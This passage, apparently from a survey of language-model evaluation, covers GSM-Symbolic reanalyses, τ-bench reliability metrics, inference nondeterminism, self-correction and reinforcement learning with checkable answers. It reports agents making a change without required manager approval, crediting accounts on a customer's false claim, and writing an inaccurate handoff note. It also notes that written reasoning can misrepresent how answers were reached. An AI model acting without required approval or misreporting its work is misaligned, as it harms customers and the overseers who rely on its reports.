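Much of the dispute that followed concerned the plain variants, where only names and numbers change. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post published by the machine learning conference ICLR, applied standard significance tests to the published scores. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the variants than on the originals and one did significantly better. Scores also varied between sets of 100 problems about as much as chance would produce. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each of 100 independent problems,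 its score has a standard deviation of about 2 points from set to set. At a 50% chance, the standard deviation is 5 points. The spread therefore grows as problems get harder, whether or not the model is matching patterns.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models. Their analysis addressed the fact that the 5,000 test questions are not independent, because whatever makes a template easy or hard for a model affects all 50 of its variants. If a model misunderstands the toy problem and adds the total where it should subtract, it will probably make that mistake in all 50 variants. Similarly, asking 100 people a question 50 times each does not produce a survey of 5,000 people. A statistical test that treats the variants as independent will make a difference look more certain than it is.

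Długosz and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which gives every template its own level of difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u_t + b·V

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the average level, and u_t is how much easier or harder template t is than average. V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, so b measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. To measure the uncertainty in b, they recalculated it 2,000 times on random selections of whole templates, because selecting single questions would have repeated the original mistake.

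Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, all for the worse. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold. After a correction for this, only phi-2's change remained significant. Its score fell from 60.0% on the original problems to 39.7% on the variants.

The variants were also harder for a reason unrelated to recall. The toy template uses larger numbers than the original problem. Its total is at least 100 and its answer at least 85, compared with 62 and 14 in the original, so it can never generate the original problem. The analysis in ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller, more natural ones. That 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark, though one template may not be typical.

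Długosz and colleagues found that the variants overall contained larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also asked phi-2 to write a short Python function, which a computer then ran. With this method, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so the drop disappeared. Phi-2 had apparently been setting up the problems correctly but making arithmetic errors.

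Arithmetic is probably not the full explanation, though. Phi-2 also lost 6 points on GSM1k, where Zhang and colleagues had matched the size of the answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2's solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants, a difference too small to account for a large drop.

A drop that isn't statistically significant could still be real. With only 100 original problems, each model's score on them is uncertain by several points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, but they all faced the same originals with the same smaller numbers, which could have pushed all their results in the same direction.

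Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone either understands a problem and solves it every time or does not understand it and fails every time, so changing a name should never change the result. They show that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 does not behave this way. This is good evidence that the model lacks robustness, but weaker evidence that it cannot reason, since a person who understands a problem can also make a slip.

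Another weakness of the published scores is that several pairs of models have identical results on the variants, including Llama-3-8B and its instruction-trained version, both at 74.6%. Długosz and colleagues measured 47.4% and 69.9% for these models. The only significant improvement in the earlier reanalysis was Llama-3-8B's, so it may have come from a misplaced number in the table.

### Doubts about the irrelevant clause

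The 2026 reanalysis did not cover any of the OpenAI models or the irrelevant-clause test, which produced the largest drops in the original study. The earlier analysis in ICLR Blogposts had found those drops significant for all 25 models. A different objection is that the clauses might be relevant. A reader may take the mention that five kiwis were small as a hint that they should not be counted.

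*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its irrelevant-clause problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for the benchmark's ordinary variants. With these clauses, scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and accepted only 117 of 945 as irrelevant. For example, it rejected a clause saying that an item had been on sale at a different price the month before, but accepted one offering a discount on orders larger than the one in the problem. On the accepted problems, the three models scored only 0 to 2 points below their usual level, a difference that could be due to chance.

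GPT-4o had lost more than 30 points in the original test, so its recovery here came from the different clauses, not from a better model. But the filter may have made the test too easy. GPT-5.5 chose the clauses it found plainly irrelevant, and other language models can likely ignore those too. A second model judged the clauses and accepted 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The two often disagreed, but the drop was negligible with either selection.

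Some of the original mistakes also can't be explained by ambiguity. Liam's problem gives today's prices and asks what he should pay now, so last year's prices are irrelevant. The 2024 scores probably reflect both real errors like this and defensible readings of unclear problems, and nobody outside Apple can tell how many of each there were without the original questions.

### The format of the prompt

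A model's score can change even when the problem stays the same. Długosz and colleagues cite Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that superficial changes to a prompt's format could have very large effects on accuracy. Other studies they cite found that swapping a separator or changing the case of letters greatly changed the output, and that models of different families and sizes were sensitive to such changes.

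Prompts for GSM8K usually begin with eight solved examples. In their own experiments, Długosz and colleagues kept the example problems but rewrote the solutions. The first rewrite dropped the phrase "Let's think step by step" and put each calculation on its own line with a short introduction. Another added headings for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution. A third presented each solution as a Python function. The scores below are all for the same 100 original problems.

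| Model | Usual examples | Reworded | With headings | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 21% | 16% | 48% |
| phi-2 | 60% | 45% | 63% | 63% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 73% | 78% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 67% | 72% | 68% |

The differences in Gemma-2-9B's scores are small enough to be due to chance, but Llama-3-8B lost more than half of its correct answers when only the style of the examples changed. It often returned nothing in the new formats, so its low scores are weak evidence about its arithmetic ability. No format was best for every model, so the choice of prompt can change which of two models scores higher.

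These rewrites change wording as well as layout, and the models tested are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Current models may be much less sensitive. Most of the evidence on current models comes from tests that alter the question itself, including paraphrased instructions for agents and sets of closely related problems.

### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026, school arithmetic was too easy to separate the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents other questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. The test, which Google released in November, has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Questions in a family differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image, but the underlying task is the same. In one family, each question shows a picture of multicoloured writing. The first asks for the colour of the second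 letter in every word, and the others ask about third letters, vowels or second consonants in new pictures.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. The main score for a family estimates the chance that a model would get all four questions right on four attempts each. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

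C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The result is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four questions, so a single wrong answer among 24 cuts a family's score from 1 to 1/3.

| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
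| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models average 97% on one attempt and 86% on the stricter measure. If their errors were spread evenly and at random, the second figure would be only about 60%. It is higher because the errors are concentrated in a few questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from such questions and the other half from answers that change between attempts.

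The original questions and their variants were about equally hard. This is little evidence about recall, because Kelly and colleagues wrote all of them for the test and keep about 80% private. The results do show that a model can answer three questions in a family without error and still make errors on the fourth. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one question. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, which suggests that some changes meant to be harmless make a question harder.

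Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the errors, but a second model's classification gave 72%. More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A long chain of thought can correct a calculation error, but it won't help much if the model has misread the picture.

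The model still sometimes falls back on habits from training. In 8% of its wrong answers, it accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing the detail that had changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues attributed this kind of mistake to pattern matching in 2024, but it no longer supports their broader conclusion. Kelly and colleagues contrast these simple failures with achievements such as AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. A model could not have recalled such a new result from its training data.

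The scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered incorrectly. The test therefore contains far more traps than everyday requests do. The description "easy for people" also needs qualification, because people who tried the first question in each family, with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, got 90.8% right, which is lower than the best models' score on a single attempt. They were not asked to answer four times or to try the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%.

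## Repeating the same task, from June 2024

The strict score in Humanity's First Exam gives credit for a set of attempts only if every attempt is correct. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of score for agents in *τ-bench* in June 2024. They worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. Thousands of customers may bring such an agent the same request, and each needs the right outcome.

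### A simulated customer and a database

τ-bench has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. A second language model, GPT-4, plays the customer. It follows a written instruction that gives the customer's name, request and preferences, which the agent never sees. The agent receives a policy document, which tells it, for example, to describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent can read and change it only through function calls.

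The functions enforce only some of the policy's rules. If the agent enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error. But the airline's function for changing flights accepts changes to basic economy tickets, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to apply that rule itself.

When the conversation ends, a program calculates the score:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the agent leaves the database in the same state as the reference solution would, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Each is otherwise 0. In one retail task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change and mentions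 both 54.04 and 41.64.

This method works only if each task has a single correct outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved. The score can still be too high, because an agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but passes.

### A failed exchange

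In another retail task, Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from one order. He wants a keyboard with clicky switches, and a thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. The policy allows only one exchange call per order, so the agent has to collect both items first. In the run that Yao and colleagues published, GPT-4o went wrong halfway through:

1. Yusuf says he wants to make a couple of exchanges. He gives his name and postcode, and the agent finds his account.
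2. The agent asks which items he wants to exchange, and he describes only the keyboard. No available model meets all his wishes, so he chooses one without a backlight.
3. The agent lists the details, gets his confirmation and calls the exchange function for the keyboard alone. The order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".
4. Yusuf brings up the thermostat. The agent finds the right replacement, gets his confirmation and calls the function again, but it returns an error because the order no longer counts as delivered.
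5. The agent transfers him to a human colleague, with a note that wrongly gives the order's status as "delivered".

Both calls were well formed and had the right item numbers. The run failed because the final database contained one exchange instead of two, and after the third step the agent could not add the other. The policy tells agents to remind customers to name every item before an exchange.

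The failure also depended on how the conversation went. If Yusuf had named both items when the agent first asked, GPT-4o might have put them into one call. The simulated customer words things differently each time, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Programmers who test code generation often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

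pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts. There are 70 ways to pick four attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. With only two failures, any four attempts include at least two successes, so pass@4 is 100%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power is a simpler way to estimate pass^4 and gives about 32%, but it overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky sample raises the result by more than an equally unlucky sample lowers it.

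The right measure depends on what happens to failed attempts. A programmer with good tests can generate ten versions of a function and keep one that passes, so pass@10 is relevant. A customer service agent usually gets one chance, and a failed attempt may already have changed the customer's order.

Both measures can differ between agents with the same average success rate, like the two refund systems described earlier. In the table below, the steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, while the variable agent has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

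| Attempts (k) | Steady agent, both measures | Variable agent, pass^k | Variable agent, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 13% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 60% | 1.7% | 99.9% |

Pass^8 measures how reliably an agent repeats a success. It does not measure how many customers get bad service, since both agents fail 40% of them. The variable agent's high pass@8 is also useful, because it means no task is beyond that agent's ability.

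### The first results

GPT-4o had the best scores of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, solving 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks on one attempt. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of solving the same task on all eight attempts, was just under 25%. This would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every task, and 61% if it had either always or never solved each one. GPT-4o was therefore between these two cases, solving some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

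Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o runs in retail and traced four to faulty customer instructions. Of the other 36, 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information for the customer, 25% a wrong decision like the one in Yusuf's case, and 19% a request that the agent only partly completed.

GPT-4o made little use of the written rules for retail tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed these rules, its score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes probably came from common sense. The airline rules are harder to guess. For example, baggage allowances vary with membership and cabin class. Removing the airline rules lowered GPT-4o's score from 33.2% to 10.8%.

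### Progress on the original tasks

The 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also uses tools, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. The agent has to talk the customer through steps it cannot take itself, such as changing a phone's settings.

Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that by 2026 the leading models often solved more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on one attempt. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* warns users that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, and Sierra has since corrected many tasks, so part of the rise may come from better grading. Agents with similar average accuracy can still differ in consistency. In Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the faulty tasks, two agents with accuracies of 83.1% and 80.8% score 0.77 and 0.65 for how consistently their repeated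 runs succeed or fail.

### Searching a bank's documents

In the original tasks, the agent starts with all the rules and functions it needs. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to look for them. Its simulated bank has 698 documents about products and internal procedures, and each task requires information from an average of 18.6 of them. The agent can use 51 functions only after finding their names in the documents. The 97 tasks require an average of 9.5 function calls and as many as 33.

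Scores dropped sharply when Sierra released the test in March 2026.

| Model and access to documents | One attempt | Four out of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, searching files with terminal commands | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2, searching by similarity of meaning | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, searching files with terminal commands | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents | 39.7% | 26.8% |

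GPT-5.2 had almost the same average with both search methods, but it solved 13 tasks on all four attempts when it searched by meaning and nine when it used the terminal. A difference of four tasks could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a larger difference between having to search and having the right documents, solving nine tasks every time in the first case and 26 in the second. Searching gives an agent more opportunities to miss something or to take a different path on each run.

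Even with the right documents, Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 60% of the time. In one task, the agent must dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to raise the limit first, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another task, the customer falsely says that the bank has approved all his disputes. Many agents credited his account without checking, although the system had just shown them that a dispute was still under review.

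When given every document at once, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved no more than about 12% of the tasks, less than half of GPT-5.2's score with search.

Later models have done better. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5, which could choose among several search methods, scored 37.4% for success on one attempt and 20.6% for success on all four attempts. It made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more precise. The highest scores by December 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test, which reports 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. These scores are less than one task apart, so the three models are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis gives no score for repeated success, and its figures are not directly comparable with Sierra's.

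### The same tasks by telephone

Sierra's *𝜏-voice* turns 278 tasks from the text version into phone calls. A language model writes the caller's words, a speech program reads them in one of several accents, and other software adds street noise, phone-line compression and gaps in the sound. The caller can also interrupt. Since the tasks, functions and scoring are the same as in the text version, any drop in the score comes from the change to speech or from the voice model.

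In the first tests, voice models from three companies scored 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*. In a typical failure, the agent misheard a letter in a name or email address and couldn't find the customer's account, so the rest of the request failed too. The best score under realistic conditions rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it answers. Text models with reasoning scored about 85%.

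### Twenty attempts at each task

An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding in all of four attempts, so four attempts are too few to distinguish it from an agent that always solves the task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in shops, travel, insurance and office support. As in τ-bench, a simulated customer talks to the agent and a program checks the final records.

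| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points when scored on one attempt per task, and by 30 points when a task counts only if the model solves it on all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but few of them every time. A developer who tried each task a few times and kept the best result would greatly overestimate the model's reliability.

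Faults in the test also lower these scores, and the effect grows with the number of attempts. Shi and colleagues had people check 194 of their conversations, and in four of them, the simulated customer made a mistake that could have prevented even a perfect agent from succeeding. If such mistakes were equally likely in every task and always caused a failure, a perfect agent would score 98% on one attempt, 92% on four out of four and only 66% on 20 out of 20. These mistakes are far too rare to explain the low scores on the banking tasks, but a pass^20 below 100% does not always mean the agent was inconsistent. Li and colleagues used a different simulated customer, which may make such mistakes more or less often.

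### Why repeated runs differ

Yao and colleagues ran their agents at a temperature of 0, which nearly eliminates random sampling, the most obvious cause of variation. They set the simulated customer's temperature to 1, so much of the variation in GPT-4o's results probably began with differences in the customer's wording. Pass^k in τ-bench therefore measures robustness to different wording as well as consistency.

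Even at a temperature of 0, the same input can produce different outputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

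A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size varies with the load on the server. The batch size can change the order in which the software adds up the numbers behind each token's score, and so change the score very slightly. Thinking Machines Lab published this explanation in September 2025, and Willison, a programmer who quotes its main conclusion, found the argument convincing. Many programmers had assumed that the order varied because the processor's parallel parts finished at unpredictable times, but the lab showed that this was usually not the cause.

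Such a small change usually has no effect. But if "refund" and "exchange" have almost equal scores, it can reverse their order, so the model picks the other word and generates the rest of its answer from there. The answer a customer gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

Thinking Machines Lab released code that keeps the order of the additions the same for every batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the change and one after it, and that the change required about 34% more computing.

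### What identical outputs would fix

A developer can reproduce a failed run exactly if the numerics are fixed, the temperature is 0, and the tools return the same results. If she then changes the prompt and the output changes, she knows the new prompt caused the change.

Fixed numerics, like a lower temperature, reduce variation without correcting errors. If the input is identical every time, pass^8 will equal pass^1, no matter how many tasks the agent fails.

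Real customers also phrase the same request differently. Suppose an agent succeeds with 60% of the ways people might ask for an exchange. If eight customers each choose their own words, there is a 1.7% chance that all of them get what they asked for, even if the agent always responds the same way to identical conversations. Live search results and database changes have the same effect because they change the model's input.

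Training can make an agent succeed more consistently. In one task described in *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. Kundu and Milletari then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, rewarding it when the final records were correct. After 50 training steps, it left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts.

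Of the 507 tasks, the number that the model solved on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, so it still failed at least once on 400. The starting figure, 7.5%, is lower than the 10.9% that Li and colleagues reported for the same model, so the two evaluations probably differed in some way. The improvement suggests that the model learned more than to act less often, since that alone would have made it fail the tasks that require a change.

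## Checking and correcting reasoning, before and after September 2024

The hotel-booking agent could learn to wait for a manager's approval because a program checked the final records after every attempt. In 2023 many researchers hoped that models could manage without an outside check. In a method called self-correction, they had a model answer a question, look for mistakes in its own work, and answer again. Early reports were encouraging, with one group gaining about 7 percentage points on GSM8K and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

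### Asking a model to review its answer

In October 2023 Huang and colleagues found that these gains depended on knowing the correct answers, which a user would not have. The earlier experimenters had kept the first answer if it was right and asked the model to try again if it was wrong, so a review could turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this help, allowing up to two rounds of review.

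| Model and test | First answer | Two reviews, stopping at a correct answer | Two reviews without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

GPT-4's score on a 200-question sample of GSM8K fell from 95.5% (191 correct answers) to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% (178 correct answers) after two.

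Guessing could have produced most of GPT-3.5's assisted gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so someone who learns that the first choice is wrong and then makes two different guesses among the other four will find the right one half the time. Guessing this way would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

Unassisted review failed because the models could not tell which of their answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a correct one wrong than corrected a wrong one. Review can also more easily lower an accurate model's score, because most of its answers are already correct. GPT-4 had 191 correct answers and nine wrong ones, so a review that fixed half of the errors but made 5% of the correct answers wrong would lower its score.

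The wording of the review request made some difference. A more neutral prompt lowered GPT-4 Turbo's GSM8K score by only half a point, but no wording that Huang and colleagues tried improved scores. On a writing task with set requirements, the apparent benefit of review came from a poor first prompt. Earlier researchers had reported that review raised scores from 44% to 67%, but when Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly at the start, the first attempt scored 81.8% and review lowered that to 75.1%.

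On GSM8K, debate among copies of GPT-3.5 was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a majority vote. Three copies answered each problem, read one another's solutions and revised their own. After two rounds of debate, which took nine responses in all, they scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%. A persuasive mistake can probably spread among copies that read each other's work, which cannot happen when the responses are separate.

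### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Nobody had specifically trained those models to find their own mistakes. That changed with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the final answer with a known one in mathematics and runs tests on the code in programming. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for any other.

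DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called group relative policy optimization, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a group contains eight attempts:

1. The model writes eight solutions to one problem. Random sampling makes them differ, and two end in the correct answer.
2. The checking program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The average reward μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.433.
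3. The training software scores each attempt r by how far it lies above or below the group's average: A = (r − μ) / σ. The two correct solutions get +1.73 each, and the six wrong ones get −0.58 each.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of the correct solutions somewhat more probable and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less probable. A cap limits how much any single step can change these probabilities.

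The scores depend on how hard the problem is for the model at that moment.

| Correct attempts out of eight | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success has a large effect, and so does a rare failure on a problem the model usually solves. If all eight attempts fail, each gets a score of 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts.

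Training gives the whole solution a single score, so a mistaken step in a solution that ends correctly becomes more likely along with the rest. Single scores can also encourage checking, because a model that writes "wait", goes back and repairs a calculation is more likely to reach the right answer, and training then makes all of those tokens more likely. DeepSeek reported that such checking and backtracking appeared during training, and called one example an "aha moment".

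*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises later studies of this checking. They found that in much of it, the model seems to review its earlier steps, but the review rarely affects the final answer. Written reasoning can also misrepresent in other ways how a model reached its answer. Some of the checking may predate the reinforcement learning, since researchers have found similar reflective passages in the output of models before that training.

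### New ability or more dependable ability

Reasoning models plainly score higher on a first attempt than their base models, which are the same models before reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models could solve any problems that their base models could not. They used the pass@k metric, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, because they considered a problem within a model's ability if the model could solve it in a practical number of attempts.

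A made-up example with two problems shows how training can raise the first-attempt score and lower pass@k at the same time.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, at least one of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. In one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell steadily. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

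With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would have about a 12% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved. On AIME, it did for five of six, excluding one unclear case. The programming results were similar, and a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests in a programming problem.

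They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found these solutions typical of what the base model already tended to write. This part of the evidence is thin because it covers only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests it had learned methods the base model lacked.

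Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions more efficiently but does not extend what it can solve. That is still a large improvement for someone who gets only one answer. After training, the model solved more problems nearly every time, but there were also more that it never solved, including some it had occasionally got right before. It became more consistent by the measures in the previous section.

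The case for an absolute limit is weaker. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most were trained only on GSM8K and a set of competition problems. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, though the base model still overtook the trained one. They did not settle whether much more training would change the result.

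A group in which every attempt fails has no effect on training, so a model cannot learn directly from problems it never solves. A curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, could first teach it the easier steps, giving it some chance at the harder problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

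Results from much larger systems also make a fixed limit harder to defend. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open mathematical problems, 63% of them full solutions. No training text contained those solutions. The results do not show what reinforcement learning contributed, because nobody has published what the same model could do before it. A base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so whether it could have produced these solutions can only be answered for a stated number of attempts.

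### When a second model's check helps

If a model cannot judge its own work, another model might. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine tests. One model solved the problems, and a verifier, which could be the same model or a different one, judged each solution correct or incorrect. They measured the benefit as

gain = (share of accepted solutions that are correct) − (share of all solutions that are correct)

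This estimates the improvement from retrying until the verifier accepts a solution. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and both verifiers in the table accept 90% of its correct solutions.

| Verifier | Wrong solutions it accepts | Accepted solutions that are correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes different mistakes from the solver | 30% | 81.8% | 21.8 points |
| Makes many of the same mistakes | 80% | 62.8% | 2.8 points |

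A verifier's accuracy can be misleading. If the solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 95% accurate but has a gain of zero. Lu and colleagues tested their formula on 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and it predicted the real improvements well. The formula assumes that the solver has some chance of success. If the solver always gets a problem wrong, repeated attempts only give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer.

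Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from having them checked by a model from a different family, meaning a different developer's line or a differently trained version. A verifier accepted wrong solutions more often when the solver's solutions resembled its own. Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy as solvers by an average of 35.4 points and made them better at checking other families' work, but also more likely to accept their own mistakes.

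The gains may be small because reasoning models already do some checking before they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the R1 family, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases are only a rough sign of checking, because such passages often have no effect on the answer.

Verifiers helped most with mathematics, logic and Sudoku. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is easy to check for repeated digits, however long it took to fill in. Verifiers helped less with questions about science or everyday facts, because someone who does not know the answer usually cannot recognise it either. The largest models in the study had 72 billion parameters, so the gains may not be the same size for the leading systems of 2026.

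### Training a model to check itself

Training a model to solve problems does little to improve its ability to judge solutions. Chen and colleagues showed this in February 2026 with three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. The second copy received a problem with its own answer and was rewarded for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Half of the answers in each batch were right, so the model could not earn a high reward by always giving the same verdict.

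| Model size | Training | Judging another model's solutions | Solving problems, average of six tests | Average tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
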